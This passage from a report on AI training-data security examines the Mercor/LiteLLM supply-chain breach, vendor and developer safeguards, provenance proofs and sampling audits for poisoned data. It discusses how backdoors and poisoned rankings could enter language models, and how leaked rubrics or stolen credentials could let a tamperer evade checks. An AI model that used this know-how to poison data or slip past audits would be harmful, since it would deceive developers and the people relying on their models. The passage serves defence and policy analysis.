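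Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. When they added each round of synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it, their models did not collapse. They also analysed a simple statistical model in which the error after five rounds of replacement is five times the original error. If the data accumulates, the error is at most:

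1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 ≈ 1.46 times the original

It never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many rounds follow. In the medical example, the two original questions would always remain in the data. The exact limits apply only to the simplified model, but more widely, collapse probably results from discarding real data and is not inevitable when synthetic data is used. Developers have to know which of their data is real, which is harder for web pages written since chatbots became common.

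Keeping real data is a much weaker defence against a teacher's errors, preferences or unsafe behaviour. These can pass to a student in a single round. Adding a million real documents to a dataset with 100 insecure code examples leaves all 100 in place. Conversely, a set of synthetic answers could be entirely accurate and harmless but still leave out a rare drug reaction.

Developers who use the same synthetic dataset also share its gaps. If each developer instead has the teacher model generate a separate dataset, the reaction is unlikely to be missing from all of them by chance. But if the teacher never learned about the reaction, it will be missing from every dataset.

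## Security at data suppliers and the Mercor breach

In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems and downloaded data. Mercor's customers then included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so one break-in could have exposed the training methods of four competitors. Public accounts describe theft, and none reports altered training data. The breach still matters for model safety because an intruder with stolen passwords can sometimes change data as well as copy it.

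### How the intruder got in

Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. LiteLLM is a free package that connects a program to AI services from many companies. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM gets 97 million downloads a month.

The attack seems to have started with another tool, Trivy, which LiteLLM's developers used to scan their software for security holes. Attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March, according to a timeline from the security company Datadog in TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers say they believe this gave the attackers a way into their own release process.

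At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages, and another soon after. PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes, and they were gone by 16:00, according to *Security Townhall Updates*, a follow-up by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff). The added code searched each computer it ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, then sent what it found to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

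Forty minutes of average traffic for a package with 97 million monthly downloads is:

97,000,000 / (30 × 24 × 60) × 40 ≈ 90,000 downloads

The number of infected computers was probably lower, since many of those downloads would have been of older versions. Companies that had set their software to keep using a specific earlier version were safe.

The Next Web dates the malicious release to 27 March and says the first lawsuit against Mercor gives the same date. LiteLLM's own date, 24 March, is more reliable. It also fits Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), filed in Massachusetts, which says the intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March. The later date may come from another attack in the same campaign, which compromised the Telnyx package on 27 March.

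Mercor says it detected and blocked the activity quickly. But it also says the intruder's access lasted until 30 March, and LiteLLM's developers had published scripts for finding the malicious versions by 25 March.

### What the intruder took

Mercor confirmed the incident on 1 April and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. It did not say at the time whether any data had left its systems. On 25 June it announced that its investigation had ended and began telling some contractors that the intruder had downloaded their personal information.

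The amount of stolen data is much less certain. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) distinguishes two groups of hackers. Security researchers link the LiteLLM attack to TeamPCP, which specialises in planting malicious code in widely used software. Lapsus$, an older extortion group, later claimed to have Mercor's data. The two groups may have been working together.

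Reports of how much data Lapsus$ claimed to have taken range from "hundreds of gigabytes", in Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, to four terabytes (4,000 gigabytes), in Nolan's article. The Next Web breaks the data down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It presents the total as Mercor's finding but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. Mercor gave no total in its June statements.

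Lapsus$ published samples, including what looked like internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The group therefore probably had some real data, although an extortion group has reason to exaggerate how much.

The first lawsuit alleges that the breach affected more than 40,000 people. In its closing statement, Mercor (2026) says "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. Both could be true, since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million.

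The exposure of customers' material matters more for model safety than the exposure of contractors' passports. The Next Web, citing Wired, says the breach may have revealed how developers select data, instruct annotators and plan training. Mercor says the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers run their projects on their own platforms. It gave each customer the findings relevant to that customer, so the developers probably know more about the breach than the public does.

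### The aftermath

By 4 April Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI was investigating but kept its projects going. Meta later said it had ended the relationship as part of a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. That is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", unless Mercor was excluding Meta.

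The first class action reached a federal court in California on 1 April. By late April there were at least seven, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, a machine-written summary. Some of the claims go well beyond the breach, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* describes allegations that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the resulting data with clients, and trained AI models on recorded job interviews. Mercor disputes the claims and calls them speculative.

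The breach did little visible damage to Mercor's growth. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, according to a report citing The Information. Losing Meta was a serious setback, but most of the big customers evidently decided that replacing Mercor would be worse than staying.

### From stealing data to changing it

An intruder can copy a dataset with read access alone, but poisoning it requires write access or control of software that has it. The best time to tamper with the data would be between the vendor's final quality review and delivery. An intruder could also change the program that assembles the dataset, or the automatic test inside a reinforcement-learning environment.

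The public accounts of the breach don't include which permissions Mercor's stolen credentials carried. Mercor hasn't publicly mentioned checking for altered training data, though it may have checked and reported the result privately. An extortion group would have had little to gain from tampering with the data.

However, if LiteLLM's developers are right about Trivy, attackers in the same campaign had already stolen credentials there and used them to publish altered software under LiteLLM's name. An attacker could similarly steal credentials at a data vendor and use them to alter labels.

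Stolen documents could also help a later attacker who has no access to the vendor's systems. Suppose a rubric for legal memos has 40 criteria covering the statute, the deadline and the structure of the argument, but none requires the cited cases to exist. Anyone who read it would learn what graders reward and what they don't check. Annotator guidelines could help a planted contractor pass as a conscientious one, and a leaked list of test questions would let that contractor answer those correctly and tamper with the rest of the work.

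A vendor can respond to such a leak by replacing the test questions and revising the rubrics, much as it would change a leaked password. This is expensive when experts have to write dozens of criteria for each task. The vendor also has to know which documents the intruder took.

### Controls at the vendor

When a developer orders rankings of medical answers, the vendor's first safeguard is to check who the workers are. Identity checks can stop an impostor with a false medical degree, or one person who runs ten accounts, but not a real doctor whom a foreign state has recruited. They also leave the vendor with a store of sensitive files. Interview recordings and identity documents made up nearly three-quarters of the data that Lapsus$ claimed to have. Vendors could limit what a breach exposes by deleting these files after checking them, but they would then have less evidence in a later dispute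 about a worker's identity.

Under limited access, a doctor sees only the answers assigned to them, and an engineer's credentials open only the systems needed for the job. This limits the damage from a stolen password. If credentials also expire after an hour, an intruder can't use them the next day. Staff lose some time because they have to request access more often, including when something breaks at night.

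Keeping each customer's project on a separate system stops an intruder in one from reaching the others. Mercor says a version of this arrangement, in which customers used their own platforms, limited its breach. The vendor has to maintain several systems, and a developer that runs its own platform has to secure it.

Once the doctors have finished, the vendor can require two people to approve any change to the dataset. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this for developers' training data, and it would work at a vendor too. It stops a lone employee, or an intruder with one stolen account, from changing the data alone. But nobody can reread 10,000 rankings for every correction, so the system should show the second person which rows have changed. Even then, a tired reviewer may approve the changes without reading them, and each approval delays delivery.

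A change log records which account altered which row, and when. It can't prevent tampering, but it makes an investigation much easier. If an intruder had access from 24 to 30 March, the vendor could examine the rows that changed that week instead of distrusting the whole dataset. If the intruder used a doctor's account, however, the log would show the changes as the doctor's. The log has to be kept where the intruder can't edit it, such as in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. This storage costs little compared with paying people to investigate suspicious entries.

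The vendor can digitally sign a file at delivery so that the developer can check that nobody has changed it since. LiteLLM's developers began signing their ready-made installation files after the attack. Signing takes little effort, but the vendor must protect the signing key and the developer must check the signature. The check will not detect a false ranking that was already in the file when the vendor signed it.

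### Checks by the developer

A developer can quarantine new data by holding it for a set time before training on it, so that the vendor has a chance to discover a break-in and warn its customers. In Mercor's case, a developer that received data on 24 March and relied on public news would have needed to wait at least eight days, until Mercor confirmed the breach on 1 April. Long delays are a problem in post-training, because rankings of an old model's answers become less useful as the model changes.

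The developer can also hide test items in the work it orders. For example, it could add 200 pairs of answers for which a panel of doctors has already agreed on the better one. It would then pay for 2% more rankings and for the panel's time. Like vendors' own test questions, these items catch careless workers and crude tampering more easily than they catch a few altered rankings, and they are useless against anyone who has a list of them.

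Banerjee and Aarne suggest a similar test for the developer's own filters, which they call canary testing. The developer plants samples that it knows are malicious. If the filters let one through, somebody may have tampered with them, or they may have a bug. The developer must make sure it never trains on the planted samples.

Having a second vendor label some of the same items can reveal tampering or bias at one vendor that the other doesn't share. Relabelling a tenth of the items would add about 10% to the labelling cost, rather than doubling it as relabelling everything would.

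Honest disagreement makes the results of duplicate labelling hard to interpret. Suppose two honest doctors would disagree on 25% of pairs, and someone at the first vendor has reversed 1% of its rankings. Among 1,000 relabelled pairs, the expected number of disagreements would rise only from 250 to 255, because some reversed rankings would match the second doctor's choice. Duplicate labelling is therefore much better at detecting a broad slant than a small backdoor. It works best on questions with clear answers, where any disagreement needs explaining.

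### Official guidance and what companies disclose

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. Its recommendations include tracking where data came from, using digital signatures, restricting access and encrypting stored data. There is no legal penalty for ignoring the guidance. Most of these measures protect data after somebody has written it, so they offer less protection against an authorised contractor who enters a false ranking.

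Banerjee and Aarne argue that security standards for AI have concentrated on secrecy. RAND, a research organisation, has published a detailed framework for preventing the theft of model weights (a model's parameters), but they found no equivalent for integrity. They propose that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, write voluntary standards covering both, with three levels of protection:

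| Proposed level | Attackers it should withstand | Attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal groups and insiders | About 10 people and up to $1 million |
| 2 | Standard operations by capable foreign intelligence agencies | About 100 people and up to $10 million over a year |
| 3 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people and up to $1 billion over several years |

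TeamPCP and Lapsus$ presumably belong in the first row. The LiteLLM attack affected thousands of companies, including Mercor, so Mercor's defences may have been no worse than average. But average defences seem inadequate for a company that helps shape several leading models, especially if states are the most likely to attempt sabotage.

Mercor has described its security improvements in unusually specific terms. It says it has audited all the outside software it depends on and tightened its cloud and network rules. It also says it changes its credentials regularly, hires independent researchers to attack its systems, and monitors for intrusions around the clock. These measures address how the intruder got in and would also hinder an intruder who wanted to alter data.

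The list doesn't include two-person approval of dataset changes, signed deliveries or a recheck of existing labels. Mercor may do all of these without advertising them, and a breach announcement focuses on the breach. Although a customer would learn a lot from the announcement about how Mercor keeps intruders out, they would learn very little about how it would detect a dishonest employee.

Vendors often cite a general security certificate, such as one for the international standard ISO 27001. The auditor examines how the company manages security risks, including who has access to systems and how staff handle incidents, but doesn't ask doctors to judge the medical answers again. A vendor could meet every requirement and still deliver rankings that favour false reassurance because its guidelines asked for agreeable answers. A contractor who deliberately ranks the worse answer higher doesn't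 break any access rule either, since contractors are allowed to enter rankings.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a related problem with trained models. Since nobody can repeat a training run and get an identical file, checking a model's hash can't confirm that its maker followed the stated procedure. Human labels have the same weakness. LiteLLM's developers could check their older releases against the source code, but a ranking has no source code to check it against. A signed statement that two doctors reviewed every answer doesn't show that either of them read the answers carefully.

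### Bringing the work in-house

A developer could avoid vendors by hiring its own annotators. It could then check their backgrounds, control their accounts and keep its own logs. A mistake in their work would also be less likely to reach competitors' models. But the developer would have to do the recruiting that vendors sell as a service, finding doctors, lawyers and engineers for projects that may last only a few weeks.

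In-house data can leak too. In April 2026 Meta introduced the Model Capability Initiative, which collected detailed records of employees' activity at work to improve its AI systems, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported that Meta paused the programme in June because sensitive data had become visible across the company.

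*Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, October 2026) reports a separate incident in which hackers used stolen credentials to take source code and employees' information from Meta's GitHub repositories. Meta had dropped Mercor over security, but its own systems were also vulnerable to stolen credentials.

A sensible compromise is for the vendor to recruit the workers while the developer runs the platform they use. The developer then controls access and keeps the logs, and no vendor employee needs to handle the finished dataset. Many of Mercor's customers already seem to work this way. This arrangement doesn't remove the risk from the workers, or from any guidelines or environments that the vendor writes.

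### Using several vendors

How a developer divides its work among vendors matters more than how many it hires. If one vendor does all the medical rankings and another does all the legal ones, the developer can survive the loss of either, but it can't use one to check the other. Giving both vendors a shared set of questions lets the developer compare their answers. A small contract with a spare vendor also makes it easier to stop using a compromised one, as Meta did with Mercor.

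Each additional vendor sees some of the developer's instructions and could leak them. Vendors also use some of the same contractors and chatbots, and run much of the same software. The Next Web reports an estimate that LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments. Two vendors with different owners and doctors could both have installed the malicious version of LiteLLM on the same morning.

A developer can't expect its vendors to use entirely different software. Cesarano and Monperrus examined a typical collection of 48 open-source projects for building and running AI systems and found that the projects depended, directly or indirectly, on 11,508 packages. But a developer can ask its vendors to wait a few days before installing new versions, which would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM releases. This would also delay urgent security fixes unless the vendors made exceptions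 for them.

### Government exercises and shared warnings

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government pay for regular red-team exercises, in which experts attack a company's systems with its permission. They cite as precedent a 1997 exercise called Eligible Receiver, where a National Security Agency team using only publicly available tools exposed serious weaknesses in military networks and critical infrastructure.

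Intelligence agencies and specialist firms would split the work, because few people are expert in both break-ins and machine learning. The agencies would try to reach training data and computing systems. The firms would start with some access already granted and try to poison a model on isolated test equipment, to avoid ruining a real training run. One or two companies would volunteer for the pilot. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for leading developers with large federal contracts.

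Such exercises could show whether poisoned data would get past a real company's staff and procedures, which the laboratory experiments leave open. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that test equipment makes the exercise less realistic, and they are unsure how to test attacks on pretraining data at all. Their plan also focuses on AI developers. To test the vendor route, a red team would need to submit marked false rankings through an ordinary contractor's account at a company like Mercor and see whether anyone noticed. That would require the vendor's consent and a reliable way to remove the rankings afterwards.

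Banerjee and Aarne also propose an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, run by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks warn one another about attacks through a similar body. The White House's AI Action Plan also calls for an AI centre, but for operators of critical infrastructure that use AI. Banerjee and Aarne want to include the companies that build the models. Some developers already share information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but without government participation or the legal protection that Banerjee and Aarne think is necessary. They want an explicit exemption from competition law so that developers can discuss poisoning attacks without risking an antitrust case.

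Sharing warnings about a breach could help considerably when several developers use the same supplier. Mercor gave each customer only the findings specific to that customer. If one developer later found altered rankings in a delivery from late March, the others might not know to check theirs. A useful warning would include the vendor's name, the affected deliveries, the dates of the intrusion and whether the intruder could have changed data. It would not need to include the data itself.

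The proposed members are five AI developers, four cloud companies and several government agencies. Annotation vendors and Common Crawl are not on the list, although they may be the first to learn of a problem with their data. Vendors might hesitate to join because a warning, even a false one, could drive away customers and provide evidence for lawsuits. The centre could reduce that risk by labelling early warnings as unconfirmed and sending them only to companies that had received the affected data, but it would first need to know which companies those were.

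## What provenance records can prove

If a vendor discovers that someone altered its March deliveries, its customers need to find out which of their models were trained on the altered data. This requires records that connect each example's author to the finished model. Most of these records are easy to keep for new data. The hardest thing to prove is that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset.

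### One ranking's path into a model

Suppose a doctor on a vendor's platform compares two replies to a user with chest pain and prefers the one that urges the user to call emergency services. Several parties handle the ranking before it affects a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's parameters.

| Stage | What to record | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Account, time, version of the guidelines, any AI tool used | The doctor passes the task to someone else or secretly uses a chatbot |
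| Vendor | Reviewer, corrections, batch number | Staff merge batches and drop the record numbers |
| Developer | Vendor, delivery date, hash of the file as it arrived | An engineer copies the file under a new name |
| Training mixture | Filters and their versions, rewrites, number of repeats | A model rewrites the replies without a link to the originals |
| Checkpoint | Exact mixture and its order, code, settings, starting model | The developer combines several models without listing them all |

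Filtering can also hide a supplier. If two vendors deliver the same text and the developer keeps one copy, a log of that copy lists only one of them.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every change to the data. For synthetic data, they also recommend recording which model wrote each sample, because hidden preferences pass most easily between closely related models. For purchased data, they suggest chain-of-custody records, but say more research is needed on how a vendor can credibly assure a buyer.

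Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving a snapshot of the model at each training step, and warn that storage would become a major bottleneck. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. Copies from 100,000 steps would fill 6.4 petabytes, about two-thirds the size of Common Crawl's archive in early 2024.

### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

Cryptographic hashes, which change whenever a file does, work for rankings as well as for images. With a Merkle tree, a vendor can publish one hash for a whole batch of rankings instead of a separate hash for each. To build the tree, a program hashes each record, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains.

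Take a batch of four rankings with the toy hashes 12, 47, 30 and 85, where the third is the chest-pain ranking. To combine two hashes, double the first, triple the second, add the results and keep the last two digits:

Records 1 and 2: 2 × 12 + 3 × 47 = 165, which gives 65

Records 3 and 4: 2 × 30 + 3 × 85 = 315, which gives 15

Root: 2 × 65 + 3 × 15 = 175, which gives 75

If someone reverses the chest-pain ranking, its hash might change from 30 to 31. The hash for records 3 and 4 then becomes 17, and the root becomes 81. Anyone could cheat this toy rule, but real hash functions produce much longer strings, and nobody has a practical way to make a false record that produces a given hash.

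The vendor then signs the root with a private key that only it holds, and the developer checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds and the root is still 75, the batch hasn't changed since somebody with the vendor's key signed it.

The developer can later prove to an auditor that the chest-pain ranking was in the batch without showing the other three. It hands over that ranking, the hash 85 and the combined hash 65, and the auditor recalculates the root. For a batch of a million records, 20 extra hashes are enough.

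A valid signature doesn't show that the doctor was honest, that the vendor kept its key safe, or that the developer trained on the signed batch rather than a different one.

A public log makes it harder for a vendor to swap old data unnoticed. If the vendor posts each root to a log that accepts only new entries, it can't quietly replace the March batch in June and present the replacement as the original. Sigstore, a service for signing software, already uses this kind of log.

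Hashes could also show that two developers received the same batch, because their roots would match. But one extra record changes the root, so the developers would have to compare the hashes of individual records to find deliveries that only partly overlap.

### Documentation and how well it works

Dataset documentation is often incomplete or wrong. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted more than 70% of licences and had error rates above 50%. A later audit of nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets found that fewer than a third had restrictive licences, even though more than 80% of the source material carried restrictions on commercial use. Information about the original sources had evidently been lost as people assembled and republished the data.

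Those audits examined licences, which are easier to check than authorship or tampering. A dataset with the right licence can still contain poisoned examples. The error rates don't apply to vendors' private deliveries, which come with contracts, but do show how unreliable records become when nobody has to keep them accurate.

A datasheet or dataset card describes a dataset's contents, collection and known biases. A bill of materials lists a product's components, and two common formats for software, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for datasets and models. SLSA and in-toto, two software security frameworks, add signed statements about how a file was made.

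Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these tools don't yet fit AI. Cards and bills of materials describe individual items without connecting them across companies. SLSA and in-toto are designed for products that each come from a single source through repeatable steps. But a student model comes from both a teacher and a dataset, and its training seldom gives exactly the same result twice. An attacker who controls the training cluster could also produce valid records for a poisoned model.

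Adoption seems patchy. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that found that provenance information on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, was often incomplete and rarely signed. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) reported some early use of SLSA for fine-tuning. They knew of no other framework that used a bill-of-materials format to track a model's components.

### Proving what a model trained on

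In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer gives an auditor a transcript containing the data, the code and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then looks for signs that the checkpoints came from that data.

One test exploits a short-lived kind of memory. Just after a model trains on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well. The auditor measures this as:

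memorisation = average error on unseen text − error on the passage

The score is the error on unseen text minus the error on the passage, so errors of 3.2 and 3.0 give a score of 0.2. In an honest transcript, the average score for each segment of data peaks at the checkpoint saved immediately after training on that segment, a pattern that invented checkpoints don't show.

The method also makes it hard to design fake data that would lead to the same model. The developer must calculate the model's random starting parameters and the order of the data from hashes of the data. Changing even one character changes both, so a forger can't choose an example to suit the point in training when the model will see it.

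Extra data is harder to catch because the auditor can't test for passages it has never seen. Instead, the auditor has to retrain part of the model and check whether the result matches. In the main experiment, the team trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 18 segments of about 490 million tokens each. The smallest addition it tested was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250-document backdoor described earlier needed about 420,000 tokens, a sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't spot planted backdoors. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't fix that data in advance.

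A more thorough auditor could repeat the entire training run. The copy would normally drift from the original, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this for small models by having the developer record certain rounding decisions for the auditor to copy. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore go too far in ruling out exact reproduction, although nobody has demonstrated it for a leading commercial model.

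Srivastava and colleagues store the checkpoints' hashes in a Merkle tree. If the auditor's root differs from the developer's, the auditor and developer compare branches until they find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten comparisons. A judge can then settle the dispute by repeating only the training between that checkpoint and the previous one.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

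A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) applies this to training. The developer first commits to a dataset, for example by publishing its Merkle root, and then proves that the model came from training on that dataset.

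*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets outsiders ask questions about training data without seeing it. An auditor could presumably ask whether the dataset included any record from a recalled vendor batch. Audits cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. But the researchers say the method doesn't protect against data poisoning. It can prove that a model was trained on the committed data, but the proof would hold even if someone had poisoned that data first.

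Other researchers have reduced the computation needed by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) covers only LoRA fine-tuning and links its proof to a list of data sources, licences and processing steps. It reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving time per step. The paper is a weak source, with long digressions on subjects such as Wi-Fi gesture recognition, so its results need independent replication. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, such as a hospital's patient records, without proving each training step. The signature shows that the authority approved the data, not that the data is sound.

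*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) works with larger models but leaves the training data out of the proof. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. This stops the developer from swapping in a better model for the test, but it can't show which vendor's data shaped the model.

### Secure hardware

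Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, so an outsider can check what is running. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a system from the company EQTY that also uses the hardware's keys to authenticate the data that a developer loads for training. An auditor still needs detailed logs of that data to use the signatures.

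*Atlas*, a prototype from Intel Labs, combines this hardware with hashes, signatures and a public log. Each stage's signed record includes the hashes of the records before it, so an auditor can trace a model back through fine-tuning to its data. In preliminary tests on small models, the system slowed training by less than 8%.

Estimates of the slowdown for larger jobs vary widely. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on four protected chips took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for the largest version of GPT-2. Sending data between the chips in bigger chunks cut the GPT-2 figure to about three times as long. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) reported a slowdown of 10% to 13% on eight of Nvidia's Blackwell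 chips. They work for Confidential.ai, tested one machine and did not check whether the protection was secure. Leading developers train across many machines, where the slowdown could be quite different.

The methods rest on very different assumptions:

| Method | Largest model tested, in parameters | Reported cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript checks (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion | 1.3% of training computation, plus any retraining | The developer trusts the auditor with its data and model |
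| Repeated training (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million | A second training run | The auditor has the data and the rounding record |
| Proof of training (Abbaszadeh and colleagues) | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | The cryptography is sound |
| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main calculations | The auditor's test is a good one |
| Secure hardware (Asad and Grunseid) | About 43 billion | 10–13% slower training | The chips and their keys are secure |

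At 22 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps in sequence would take more than four years. Faster systems exist, and *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for another network with 10 million parameters. An earlier announcement of that system, from IACR (2023), a cryptographers' association, gave a time of under a minute for 200 million parameters, which is still far smaller than a commercial model.

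Secure hardware is therefore the most plausible route for large models, but it too can be a single point of failure. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one chip can destroy all the security guarantees. If every developer relied on the same chip maker, a design flaw in its chips could undermine all their records.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) offers a compromise for older equipment. A protected processor keeps the model and the evidence, ordinary chips do the heavy calculations, and the protected processor repeats a random sample of those calculations. These spot checks work well against frequent tampering but can easily miss rare tampering. If a developer tampers with one of 1,000 steps and the processor repeats 50 at random, the chance of catching it is only 5%.

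### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template, issued in July 2025, covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. In it, providers name large public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains and any commercially available models used to generate synthetic data. They need only give a general description of private datasets that aren't publicly known.

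These summaries could show that two developers both used Common Crawl or the same teacher model, but they probably wouldn't reveal a shared annotation vendor, since each developer could describe its purchases in general terms.

California's AB 2013, as enacted in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, how the developer cleaned them, and whether it bought or licensed any of them. Because the summary only has to be high-level, a developer that used data from Mercor could list its source as "commercial data vendors" instead of naming the company, and readers would not learn of the connection.

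Neither law requires hashes or a list of deliveries, so if someone altered a vendor's March batch, the published summaries would look the same. This limits the laws' usefulness for security, but they are meant for other purposes, such as helping copyright holders.

### Confidentiality and independent audits

Developers have good reasons not to publish complete records. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that licences may forbid disclosure, that training methods can be trade secrets and that openness may invite lawsuits. An attacker could also use a detailed log to learn which filters a developer uses and which vendors supply its safety data.

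An independent auditor could inspect the records without making them public. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that this is practical, because the auditor would need rare expertise and strong security, and there is often no candidate whom both sides trust. An auditor who held several developers' data would also be an attractive target for attackers, and one break-in could expose all of it.

However, an auditor could trace a bad batch with less access. Each developer could give the auditor only the hashes of its vendor records and a list of the models trained on them. When a vendor reported a problem, the auditor could match the hashes and privately warn the affected developers. Anyone who stole the list would learn which developers shared suppliers, but couldn't read the rankings. The auditor would still have to inspect some of the developers' systems, because a developer could leave an embarrassing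 batch off its list.

This arrangement also depends on the records staying recognisable. If a vendor changes the punctuation for one customer, the same ranking gets a different hash. Vendors could avoid this by giving each original item a permanent number and including that number in every version they sell.

Choi and colleagues suggest a similar approach for checking the training itself. The developer would normally disclose only hashes. When the auditor needs to run tests, the developer would load the full data and model onto an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

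### New vendor data, old crawls and synthetic data

Good records for new vendor data are feasible now. The vendor already knows which account wrote each ranking, and the hashes for a million records take up about 32 megabytes. Developers can require signed batches and permanent record numbers in their contracts. It is harder to know what happened before the worker pressed "submit".

Some of the provenance of old web crawls can't be recovered. A hash calculated today can't show that an archive from 2019 was intact until now, although matching copies held by separate organisations would make it unlikely that anyone altered the archive after it was copied. Nobody can reconstruct who wrote most of the pages, and many have since changed or disappeared.

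Developers can still check what they did with an old crawl. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating the repeatable parts of a model's production from the parts that vary. If a developer kept the original files, the filtering code and its settings, an auditor could run the filters again and compare hashes. That would expose a document somebody inserted after filtering, but not a poisoned page that was in the crawl from the start.

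Synthetic data is the easiest kind of training data to document as a developer generates it, because software can automatically save the prompt, the settings, the date and the name of the teacher model with every answer. For an open-weight teacher, the software can also save a hash of the exact model. A commercial service usually gives its customers only a name, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that providers can change the model behind that name without notice. The record also goes back only one generation unless the teacher's developer kept good records.

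## Testing data and finished models for tampering

Provenance records can't show whether a vendor's rankings were honest. To check that, someone has to examine the data itself or the model trained on it. Both are much easier when the examiner knows what to look for, which is seldom the case with a backdoor.

### How many records to check

The simplest test is to draw records at random and read them. Suppose a dataset of D records contains 250 poisoned ones, the number that planted a backdoor in the pretraining experiments described earlier. Each record drawn has a probability of 1 − 250/D of being clean. If an auditor draws m records, the chance that at least one is poisoned is:

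1 − (1 − 250/D)ᵐ

For this to reach 95%, the part after the first minus sign has to fall to 5%, so:

m = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 250/D)

For a web corpus of a billion documents, m is about 12 million, and for a vendor batch of 50,000 records, it is about 600. Both samples are around 1.2% of the dataset. At a minute per record, an auditor could read the vendor sample in ten hours, but the web sample would take 200,000 hours, or about a century of full-time work.

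The auditor must also recognise a poisoned record in the sample. An auditor who recognises only one in ten poisoned records needs a sample ten times as large, or about 6,000 records from the vendor batch and 120 million from the web corpus. No sample is large enough if the poison is a reversed ranking that looks like an honest mistake.

Investigators can have a model read the data for them. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate 100 random conversations from each of their poisoned datasets on a five-point scale of concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, it gave seven conversations the top rating, five of which were poisoned. At 3.125%, it gave three the top rating, one of which was poisoned. A random hundred from the second dataset would contain about three poisoned conversations, so the monitor probably missed some, but an investigator would have had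 only three conversations to follow up. The poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, which makes them much easier to spot than a ranking that puts a slightly worse medical answer first.

### Filters and false alarms

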